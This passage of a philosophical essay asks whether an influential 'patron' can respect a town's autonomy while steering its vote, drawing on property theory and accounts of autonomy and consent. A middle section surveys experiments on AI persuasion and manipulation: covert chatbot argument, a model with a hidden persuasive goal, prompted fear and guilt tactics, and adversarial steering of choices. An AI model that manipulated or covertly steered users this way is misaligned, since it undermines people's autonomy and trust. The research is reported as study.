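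The town has sold all its land, although all three voters would rather have kept it. They all foresaw this, and nobody voted foolishly. To save the land, they would have had to agree to reject every motion, but at the last vote the teacher and the farmer would both have gained by breaking the agreement and taking the lease.

Ali and colleagues prove that a chairman who can hold enough rounds of voting can always get his favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is some change that both he and a majority would prefer. This condition nearly always holds if policies vary along three or more dimensions. It also holds if he can attach payments or local projects to his motions, and then three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. So a patron who fears that he can't get what he wants from a vote on land alone could add the village hall and the tax rate to the motion.

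The town has some defences. Other researchers have found that voters constrain the chairman severely if they can reconsider indefinitely, so his power depends on a deadline. His power also depends on the town voting more than once, because he would lose unanimously in a single vote between keeping the land and selling all of it. He must also control the motions, but the right to vote doesn't prevent one person from doing so.

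### Changing what a refusal costs

Nozick noticed an awkward consequence of his own theory of property. "A person might trap another by purchasing the land around him", he wrote, in a passage that Dominiak (2019) quotes in *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?*. Nobody attacks the trapped man or takes anything of his, but he can't leave home without trespassing. Similarly, the patron could buy every field and track around the common. The town would still own the common and could still vote on it, but it couldn't get any sheep there, so it would have little reason to keep the land.

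The libertarian Murray Rothbard held that a person is free when nobody invades his ownership of his body and legitimate property. By that definition the trapped man is still free, because his neighbours have invaded neither. Frank van Dun, also quoted by Dominiak, thinks it absurd to say that people who turn a man's property into his prison are respecting his freedom. Walter Block expects sensible people to insure their access before buying land. But Nozick had already noted that enemies who buy enough land can surround anyone, whatever rights of exit he has arranged.

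Dominiak would rather fix the problem within the theory, using an example from Block in which someone comes to own a ring of land by being the first to work it. If his right to the ring is absolute, he can keep everyone out of the hole too, which gives him a right over land that he has never touched and that, by assumption, nobody has a right to. Dominiak concludes that libertarians must accept *easements by necessity*, which are rights to cross someone's land when there is no other way to reach one's own. The town could use one to reach its common.

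An easement doesn't help with the mill, because the town has no right to have it stay open. If the patron told the voters he would close it unless they sold, he would be making a threat and breaking his oath. So he closes it without mentioning the land. Neither vote now carries a penalty, since the mill will stay shut either way. But a family that turned down his price while its wages were coming in may well accept it after six months without them, and would be sensible to do so.

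G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, thought that cases like this show how little a purely formal right can be worth. He was criticizing the idea of self-ownership, which he took to be the foundation of Nozick's philosophy. Cohen (1986) defines it in *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* as the claim that each person is the rightful owner of himself and his powers, and may use them as he wishes as long as he isn't aggressive towards others. He imagined two people, Able and Infirm, who each own themselves and jointly own the world's land and materials. Only Able can produce food, but he can't even dig without Infirm's permission. The two therefore have to bargain, and Cohen argued that Able's talent wouldn't earn him a larger share.

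The obvious objection is that Able's self-ownership is then worth nothing to him, because he can do nothing with himself unless somebody else agrees. Cohen accepted this and turned it against Nozick. Nozick's worker Z owns no property and must sell his labour to a capitalist or starve, so he can't do anything without the capitalist's agreement either. If Able's self-ownership is merely formal, so is Z's, and a defender of capitalism can't object to Able's situation while accepting Z's. Cohen came back to the subject in *Are freedom and equality compatible?* (1995).

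Nozick did not think that Z had a just grievance. According to Cohen, he held that a person without property has a just grievance only if he is worse off than he would have been had the world stayed in common ownership, and he thought workers under capitalism were unlikely to be. Tom Palmer objected to the bargain between Able and Infirm on the grounds that Able can threaten to work less, so Infirm may have to accept a smaller share. *Self-and world-ownership* (1998), a rejoinder on Cohen's side, replies that Palmer and other critics have misunderstood the purpose of the example. That seems fair for the town, where the point is that someone can own himself and still need another person's permission for everything he does, however they would divide the food.

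Libertarians have a better reply, that a world of two people is misleading. Adding property owners to Z's world gives him more possible employers, or perhaps a chance to work for himself, whereas adding joint owners to Able's world means he needs more people's permission. Widerquist, in *A Dilemma for Libertarianism*, responds that the problem would also arise if 95 per cent of the people on an island owned all the land and set up a government over the rest. The libertarian reply is mostly convincing in a large city with thousands of employers, but not in a town with one mill. Even in the city, Z's protection comes from the other employers, since his formal rights are the same in both places.

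### Changing what people want

The ceiling on honest persuasion depends on the voter's threshold, which depends on how much she cares about the common. She would sell at a 0.5 chance of flooding, but if she cared less, she would sell at a lower chance. If her threshold fell to 0.4, the patron's survey could succeed 75 per cent of the time. At 0.3 he wouldn't need a survey, because she already thinks the chance is that high. Bayes's rule ties a rational person's later beliefs to her earlier ones, but there is no similarly accepted rule for wants. So the patron may have more to gain from changing what people want than from changing what they know.

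Over twenty years, he might build a good sports ground on the other side of town, give prizes for private gardens, and pay for the school's trips to the city. Children grow up without ever grazing an animal or picking blackberries on the common, and by the time the vote comes, most people regard it as scrub that would sell for a good price. They know all the relevant facts and nobody has pressured them. Even by Sen's definition, no right has been violated, because the town gets exactly what it prefers.

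This is Lukes's third form of power, which he called the "supreme exercise" of power in a sentence quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013). It doesn't require a deliberate act. Lukes drew heavily on a study by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and which depended on the company for jobs, waited until 1962. Crenson's explanation was that people in Gary hardly raised the matter because they expected the company to object, while the company itself did almost nothing. In the same way, a patron who owns the mill might find that nobody proposes protecting the common.

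Parents, teachers and friends also shape what people want, so Lukes needed a way to tell when such influence counts as power over someone. His answer was that it does when it goes against her interests. But what her interests are is partly a question of value, as Lukes admitted. If they are simply what she now wants, the patron has done her no harm. If they are what she would have wanted without his efforts, one has to know how she would have turned out, and perhaps her neighbours would have lost interest in grazing anyway. People also tend to stop wanting what they think they can't have, so some of the change may be the town's own adjustment to the patron's power.

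### Changing who votes

Suppose the town has 1,000 voters, of whom 600 want to keep the land and 400 want to sell it. The patron may be unable to change anyone's mind, but he owns fields on the edge of town, where he can build houses and rent them cheaply to people from elsewhere. These newcomers will have no attachment to the common, and they will qualify to vote once they have lived there long enough. If 260 of them come and nine in ten favour the sale, there will be 634 votes for selling and 626 against, though none of the original voters has changed their mind.

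Alternatively, he could reduce the number of opponents. If most of them work at the mill and he closes it, some will leave to find work, and once 201 have gone, the vote is 400 to 399. So closing the mill can win him the land both by making the people who stay more willing to sell and by causing some who would never sell to leave.

James Michael Curley, who was mayor of Boston four times between 1914 and 1950, did something similar. He depended on the city's poor Irish voters. His taxes and his abuse of richer citizens of English descent encouraged many of them to leave the city, so his opponents lost their votes. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer called this the Curley effect. Curley used the powers of his office, whereas the patron needs only his own land and money.

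The game form gives no protection here because it takes the list of people as given. Another rule, in this case one about residence, determines who is on the list. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* makes the related point that one can't analyse a legal right properly without looking at the whole legal system it belongs to. The town could require ten years' residence before anyone votes on the common. This would slow the patron down, but it would also deny honest newcomers a say, and it wouldn't bring back the families who left.

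None of these five methods requires the patron to lie, threaten anyone or break a rule. Several don't require secrecy either. The judge knows why the prosecutor chose the blood test, the three voters foresee every one of the chairman's motions, and everyone in town can see that the mill has shut. The methods cost more than swapping a ballot, some take years, and any of them may fail. The patron's oath therefore makes getting the land more expensive and less certain, but if he is rich and patient he can still expect to get it.

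## How far steering moves real people

How much the patron can achieve depends on how strongly people respond to what he arranges around them. Researchers have measured this in experiments where participants choose freely while someone else controls the rewards, the layout of the options or the arguments they hear. The effects range from almost nothing to a large majority of choices, and they depend a good deal on how much of the participant's situation the experimenter controls.

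### Arranging the rewards

Experimenters get the most control in very simple games. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice can steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Participants repeatedly pick one of two options on a screen, and some picks earn a small reward. The contestants decide when each option gives a reward, and try to get participants to favour one of them.

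Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to steer people's choices in a version of this task. They first trained a neural network on records of 484 people playing the game, so that it could predict a person's next choice. Over many games against this simulated person, they then trained a second program, the adversary, to get one option picked as often as possible while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each option. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they picked the target option 70 per cent of the time. One might have expected 50 per cent, since the two options carried equal rewards.

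The program did this by timing the rewards. If it predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a woman will go left next time, she has only a one in ten chance of finding a reward placed on the right. If all 25 rewards on the right came at such moments, she would collect two or three of them, whereas she would collect 22 or 23 of 25 rewards placed on the left at such moments. She would reasonably conclude from what she had seen that the left has more rewards. A patron could do something similar by paying for equal numbers of fairs on the common and on his sports ground, and holding the ones on the common on market days.

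The steering depended on an accurate model of the person. When the researchers trained the program against a standard learning algorithm, it steered that algorithm to the favoured option about 73 per cent of the time, but it steered the simulated human there only 58 per cent of the time.

They also tried two other games. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the program raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7, which is a small effect. The other was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could hand some to a partner. The amount handed over tripled, and the partner returned as much as he liked. A program trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and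 returned nothing in the last round. A program trained to equalise the two players' earnings also did so fairly well, so the same method can be used for kinder purposes.

Later work has not pushed the figure for the two-option game much higher. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reported that schedules built from mathematical models beat those built from psychological principles. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the best schedule used a model called CATIE. But *Behind RaCaS*, an account by a winning team, describes an entry that started from the simple psychological idea that people are drawn to an option when they can see a pattern in its rewards. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and this one got 69.8 per cent of choices, almost exactly what the 2020 program achieved.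 Seventy per cent may be near the limit for a hundred choices with balanced rewards, or it may only be the limit of these methods.

These effects are large, but the participants in the 2020 game earned a cent per reward and had no other reason to care which square they clicked. Everything they knew about the squares came from the program. The patron's voters, by contrast, have known the common since childhood and can ask each other about it.

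### Arranging the options

Thaler and Sunstein defend *nudges*, ways of arranging people's options such as enrolling staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out or rewording a tax reminder. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 450 results from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). An effect of that size would put a typical nudged person ahead of about two thirds of people who were not nudged.

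But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies comes out too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The average fell to 0.04, and they could not rule out zero. The effects also varied a great deal, so some nudges probably work even though the average is close to zero.

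DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the publication problem by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for public bodies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 8 per cent over the control groups. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kind of nudge.

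The government trials are the best guide to ordinary life because they involved real decisions and their results include all the failures. They suggest that a patron who rewrote the ballot paper or sent a well-timed letter would gain very little from a voter who already had a view. But an effect of 1.4 percentage points among a million people changes 14,000 decisions, and letters are cheap. An agent who deals with enough people can gain a lot from an effect that hardly any of them would notice in their own lives.

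### Arguing openly

People move further when someone argues with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them on opinions about British policy, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI model that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral.

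The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and they voted on which issues to argue and were paid to research them. The AI models still moved opinion further, by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
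| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. The limit on honest persuasion in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that listeners discount what they hear according to how it was produced, and these participants mostly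 did not.

The effect extended to donations in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on people's political actions and views.

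But most of the change wore off. Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. A patron who relied on argument would therefore probably influence a vote more by starting shortly before it.

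### Arguing without saying so

All these people had agreed to a paid conversation, and most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to indirect influence. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it argued openly.

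Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts come to 1 and 21 percentage points. In the town of 1,000 voters where 600 want to keep the common, a 1-point shift would move ten votes and leave the result the same. A 21-point shift would produce a vote of 610 to 390 for selling, provided that everyone agreed to the conversation and the effect lasted until polling day.

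The open conversation was about the policy from start to finish, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so we can't conclude that secrecy made its influence weaker. The comparison does show that an influencer who must wait for people to raise a subject gets little of their attention, which persuasion seems to need. This may also explain why, as *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out, there is no sign in real politics of the large effects that studies keep finding. I wouldn't rely too heavily on that absence, though, since observers would miss well-hidden influence.

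Warning people about a persuader's bias or intent reduces its influence somewhat. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions, which also reduced persuasion.

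### Telling a chatbot to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary advocacy with deliberate manipulation in nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then learned more about it. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In half of those conversations the researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other half they told it not to deceive.

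Among people who started out on the opposite side, these shares switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured:

| Topic | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference only for supplements. On the other two topics, a model with a goal but no such instruction did nearly as well. Yet in the policy conversations, where the researchers counted the listed manipulative tactics, they appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies with the instruction and 8.8 per cent without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and attacks on some other group with more. So a ban on the listed tactics would have done little to reduce the influence of a model that had only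 a goal.

The figures need some caution because the researchers used another language model to spot the tactics, and on a set of deliberately difficult cases it agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time. The cards were slanted too, so the people who read them are not a neutral baseline. The effects on action were smaller than those on opinion. About 60 per cent of people who had talked to the model put bonus money into their chosen investment, against 52 per cent of those who had read cards, and there was no reliable difference in donations to a political cause.

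Steering can even lead people to choose what is plainly worse for them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The influence was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect.

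### An abler or more patient influencer

Unlike all these experimenters, the patron has years to work with. Suppose he could move opinion by one point every eight weeks, as the covert chatbot did, for ten years. If nothing wore off, the total would be 65 points. If each point instead faded steadily at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, with about 14 per cent left after ten months, the total would level off at a little over three points, however long he went on. At the faster rate in the 2025 study, it would stay close to one. So ten years of covert influence might change almost nothing or decide an election, depending on how well the changes last, and nobody has run a covert campaign for long enough to find out.

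Changes in people's circumstances may not fade in this way. Once the patron has built his sports ground, it keeps drawing children away from the common without further effort from him. People who sell their sheep because he has bought the tracks around the land will not get the sheep back when they forget why they sold them.

It is also unclear how much more influence greater skill would bring. In the two-option game, a program with a good model of human choice did far better than one with a poor model, which suggests that a better predictor would do better still. In conversation, the AI lost its lead over expert debaters once it had to write at their pace, so its advantage may have come from how much it wrote rather than from insight. Results on tailoring messages to individuals conflict. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive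 and another in which it added little. All of these results are averages over strangers, whereas the patron knows his voters and may need to win over only a few.

Researchers have also tested only some of his methods. They varied information, presentation and small payments, mostly within a single sitting, and had ethical reasons to go no further. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements in their studies because they thought it indefensible to cause real harm. For the same reason, researchers won't close mills in randomly chosen towns to compare the votes. The small average effects of nudges and covert argument are therefore no reason to expect that closing the mill would have a small effect on the vote.

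## Extending respect to the conditions of choice

The patron can keep his oath and still get the common, because the oath protects only the vote. He could swear a stronger oath to leave intact whatever makes the townspeople's choices their own. Closing the mill might then break his oath, just as swapping a ballot would.

Respect for autonomy seems to extend to the conditions of choice. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) base the duty of respect on people's capacities and potential, including capacities that others have kept from developing. If the duty covered only people who are in fact autonomous, a society could bring up some of its members never to make up their own minds without wronging them, because they would have no autonomy to violate. A patron could use this loophole on purpose, by wearing down the town's ability to choose and then pointing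 out that there was little left to respect. An agent who accepts Laitinen and Sahlgren's view has to care about what happens to people's capacities.

### Raz's three conditions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gave an influential account of autonomy, describing an autonomous person as part author of her own life. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* lists three things such a person needs on this account: the mental capacity for autonomy, enough significant options to choose from, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

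Raz used two invented people to explain why autonomy requires options. A man falls into a pit and can neither climb out nor call for help. He has enough food and is in no pain, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman lives on a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, and staying alive takes all her strength and leaves her no chance to think about anything else. Both are sane and nobody interferes with them, but Raz held that neither leads an autonomous life. An adequate range of options has to include large matters as well as small ones and offer real variety.

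If the mill closes and there is no other work, some families in the town will be in a position a little like the woman's. They can still vote to keep the common, but for months every decision they make will depend on whether they can make the next rent payment.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks it matters that the man in the pit got there by accident. If bad luck alone can take away a person's autonomy, then being left alone by other people isn't enough to make someone autonomous. Wall also imagines someone who gets exactly the life she wants but has no say in whether she gets it, and thinks she still lacks control. So a kind patron who arranged everything as the town would wish would leave it short of autonomy. Frankfurt's Jones also falls short, because Black would have stopped him from deciding any other way. Jones may be responsible for what he did, but on Wall's view autonomy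 also depends on what a person could have done had she decided differently.

It is hard to say how many options are enough. Raz's test was whether a person's options let her exercise, over her whole life, the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, using their imagination and feeling affection. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish pass this test, although their community surely doesn't support autonomy. The test also leaves out what particular people have built their lives around. A man who has spent his life on a family farm can't just replace it with something of equal variety. Wall calls the options that someone needs in order to carry on with the life she has chosen *vital options*. Selling the common could leave a shepherd who grazes it without an adequate range of options, even if a clerk who never goes there still has one.

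Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that this is too strong. Raz's condition would be a bad one to include in the patron's oath, because the patron could decide that keeping a patch of scrub was not a good worth pursuing.

The conditions stop fewer of the patron's five methods than one might hope:

| Method | Condition that might stop it | Result |
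|---|---|---|
| Designing what voters find out | Independence | Unclear |
| Setting the order of the motions | None | Not blocked |
| Closing the mill | Adequate options | Blocked if few other livelihoods remain |
| Changing what people want | Independence | Unclear |
| Bringing in new voters | None | Not blocked |

None of the methods damages anyone's mental abilities. Two of them violate none of the three conditions, because the conditions describe individual lives. The baker, the teacher and the farmer each have sound judgement and plenty of options, and nobody threatens them, but the chairman exploits the way their votes combine. Each newcomer whom the patron brings in may be as autonomous as anyone else in town, and has gained a cheap house. To stop these methods, the stronger oath would need a further clause about the town's institutions, such as one barring interested parties from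 controlling the agenda or the electoral roll.

The two unclear cases depend on what counts as manipulation. Raz took manipulation to distort the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences, without changing her options. It is not obvious that an honest but lopsided survey or a good sports ground distorts these processes.

### Where a person's wants came from

The sports ground is the harder of these two cases, because the patron has said nothing misleading and has added to people's options. If he has undermined the children's autonomy, it must be because their indifference to the common is in some way not their own.

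Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin would ask whether the person approves of that indifference on reflection. But the patron may have shaped the approval too. We would then have to ask whether the person approves of that approval, and so on without end, a regress the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Requiring instead that all the person's desires fit together doesn't help. Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that conditioning by other people, if thorough enough, can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life.

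Christman's solution was to ask how the desire came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. Either the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or she would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. These conditions end the regress because they do not require her to approve of her own approval. A hypnotist's victim fails the test however contented she is, because hypnosis inhibited the reflection that might have led her to resist.

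The children of the town probably meet Christman's conditions. They could think clearly the whole time, and if they had noticed themselves growing fonder of football than of blackberries, they would hardly have minded. But the answer depends on how much they are supposed to notice. A girl who saw that the patron had built the ground so that she would one day vote to sell the common might have resisted strongly. Christman's conditions concern the process by which a desire developed, but they don't settle whether that process includes somebody else's reason for starting it. The answer also depends on whether we ask the girl at six, when she has no views about common land, or at eighteen, when she already has the tastes in question.

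Christman argued against a stricter test that would list processes that always destroy autonomy. For any process on the list, he could imagine a person who autonomously wanted her choices formed that way. In later work, which Quante (2012) examines in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, Christman kept the historical part of his test and added that a person must not be alienated from the desire. This is less demanding than Frankfurt's test, since someone can fail to approve of a trait without being alienated from it. The patron can easily satisfy it, because nobody in the town feels alienated from liking football.

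### Wanting what one can have

People also change their own wants to fit their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. He called such a change an *adaptive preference*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he distinguished it from learning by describing it as a "blind psychic process", which spares a person the discomfort of wanting what she can't have.

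Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) makes the idea more precise. The fox's preference is adaptive only if he would now turn the grapes down even if he could reach them. If he still believes the grapes are sweet but leaves to find other food, he is just making the best of things. When the patron buys the tracks around the common, one shepherd may sell her sheep and vote to sell the land because she can no longer get the animals there, though she would go back to grazing if the tracks reopened. Another may cast the same vote because she has persuaded herself that grazing was always a waste of time, and nobody could tell from the ballots which of them had adapted her preferences.

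Philosophers disagree about whether people act autonomously on adapted preferences. Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband and thought of the violence as painful but part of a woman's lot. Many writers treat such cases as clear failures of autonomy. Marilyn Friedman thinks a woman can stay autonomously if she has reflected critically on her situation and rejected the alternatives. Andrea Westlund thinks a woman can freely commit herself to norms that subordinate her, provided she is prepared to answer to others for doing so.

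Enoch distinguishes two values called autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has *non-alienation* if her own deep commitments determine how it goes. People usually have both, but they can have one without the other. If somebody forcibly stops a weak-willed man from breaking his diet, the man's life may fit his commitments better, but he no longer has the last word on what he eats. The patron's original oath gives the townspeople sovereignty over the common. The stronger oath is supposed to protect non-alienation too.

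Enoch then proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it, even if she endorses it completely. His main example is a woman who grew up where wives go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need, and who prefers to do the same. The problem is that a social order that violates her rights gave her this preference. The preference itself is not the problem, since another woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that expected nothing of the kind. Similarly, when Aesop's fox stops wanting grapes that grow too high for him to reach, his new preference is peculiar but still his. It would not be fully his if the grapes had belonged to him and Aesop had taken them away.

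An injustice undermines the autonomy of a preference only if it causes the preference in the right way. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man up for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. Enoch doesn't think the man's love of music is any less his own, though he admits he can't explain exactly why. How much autonomy is lost depends on how grave the injustice was and how large a part it played in shaping the preference. A person may also recover her autonomy later by understanding where her preference came from and deciding to keep it.

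This affects consent. Suppose a girl who loves music gives it up for philosophy because somebody lied to her about her talent, and then she lets you take her instruments. Enoch thinks that her permission may lack its full force, even if you were not the liar. So if someone had unjustly taught the town to think little of the common, the patron could not treat its vote to sell as fully settling the matter, even if he played no part in the teaching.

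However, Enoch's test is weak against the patron's own methods. By this test, the voters' preferences are defective only if he has treated them unjustly. If mill owners may close their mills when they like, the families' new willingness to sell passes the test. Nor can we call building the sports ground unjust because it undermined the children's autonomy. Enoch rules this out as circular, since the injustice is supposed to explain the damage to autonomy and so can't consist of it. The test needs some independent wrong, and the patron's methods involve none by ordinary standards. Enoch doesn't offer the test as a complete theory, and he allows that other things, such as false beliefs, can also make a preference less autonomous. The test works much better where people live under plain oppression than against a patient influencer who keeps the law.

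### Whether consent closes the gap

The patron might suggest a simpler rule. Whenever he plans something that could affect the vote, he will ask the townspeople first and go ahead only if they agree.

Onora O'Neill, a Kantian philosopher, examined what makes consent morally significant in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). She thought actual consent is often poor evidence, because people who depend on someone may say yes to almost anything, and because a person may agree to a proposal without seeing what it involves. She also distrusted appeals to what people would agree to if they were perfectly rational, because these can be used to justify overriding what people actually say. On her view, treating someone as a person means making it possible for her to consent or dissent, so she must be able to understand the proposal and to refuse it or ask for different terms.

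This standard is useful because the patron can apply it before anyone has answered, by asking whether the people he approaches are able to refuse. If half the town works for him and he proposes to buy its land, it is doubtful that they can, even if he never mentions the mill. Under O'Neill's standard, a strong agent therefore has to do more than a weak one. An ordinary buyer can simply make an offer, but the patron would first have to make sure that people could safely turn him down.

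Consent also covers less than it may seem to. Enoch observes that a person usually consents to one thing *rather than another*. A family that sells after six months without wages has agreed to sell rather than go without the money, but it hasn't agreed to lose the wages. Its consent to the sale therefore doesn't show that closing the mill was acceptable.

An agent with enough foresight can also cause people to consent. *Consent across power differentials* discusses this problem, of which the babysitter's difficulty is a mild form, and counts intelligence, speed and private knowledge as forms of power alongside physical force, money and allies. The patron knows how people will react to a question depending on who asks it and when, so he can't simply treat their answer as a check on himself. If he held a vote on whether to build the sports ground, he would have influenced the result, and if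 he asked people to approve that influence, he would have influenced their answer too. Frankfurt's test faces the same regress, with approval in place of consent.

The post suggests looking at agreement over time. Much of respect involves giving people room to change their minds and to raise things they couldn't foresee at first, and informing them once before a single decision leaves this out. The patron could take a lease that the town may end at any yearly vote, instead of buying the land outright. If he has a 90 per cent chance of getting the result he wants in each vote, and the votes are independent, his chance of winning ten in a row is only about 35 per cent. If his chance in each vote is 99.9 per cent, it is about 99 per cent. Repeated consent therefore protects people well against a moderately able influencer but very little against an extremely able one.

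To be able to realistically refuse the patron, the town needs something he does not control, such as its own surveyor or an income that doesn't come from him. His requests for consent would then mean more. But this protection comes from the town's own strength, which asking for consent doesn't supply.

### Choices that others have rightfully narrowed

Libertarians would say that people don't need the protection the stronger oath gives them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that when other people's actions limit someone's options, her choice is still voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The most popular man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last man and the last woman must marry each other or stay single.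 The others narrowed this couple's options without wronging them, so Nozick concluded that they marry voluntarily. By the same reasoning, the mill families sell voluntarily, because the patron had a right to close his mill.

Cohen pointed out that Nozick's test has an odd result as a claim about what makes a choice voluntary. If rightful acts can't make anyone unfree, a murderer whom the state justly imprisons is not unfree in his cell. The man in the pit raises a similar difficulty, since nobody wronged him and yet he has almost no say over his life. Brixel, writing about the external side of autonomy, notes that we ordinarily contrast autonomy with both coercion by other people and duress by unfavourable circumstances, and that a good theory should explain why both compromise it. Nozick's test doesn't help explain why unfavourable circumstances do.

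The libertarian can more plausibly argue that even if rightful acts can damage people's autonomy, it doesn't follow that anybody owes them a remedy. The last man's prospects are poor, but it would be outrageous to make someone marry him. Wall, who is not a libertarian on this point, distinguishes an *interest* in having an option from a *claim* to it. A family farmer has an interest in keeping his way of life when competition is driving small farms out of business, but he has a claim only if that interest is weighty enough to justify imposing duties on other people. If it isn't, Wall thinks we should admit that we are putting the community's economic interests ahead of some people's autonomy.

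This seems right, and it limits what the stronger oath can reasonably forbid. If the patron closes a mill that is losing money, the families lose autonomy, but he has probably not disrespected them. The couples in Nozick's story didn't marry to leave the last two with no one else, whereas the patron may be closing a profitable mill to get the land. The libertarian objection is strong against a rule that forbids every act that narrows someone's options, but it is much less convincing when one person narrows another's options to get something out of her.

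### Who decides whose choices count

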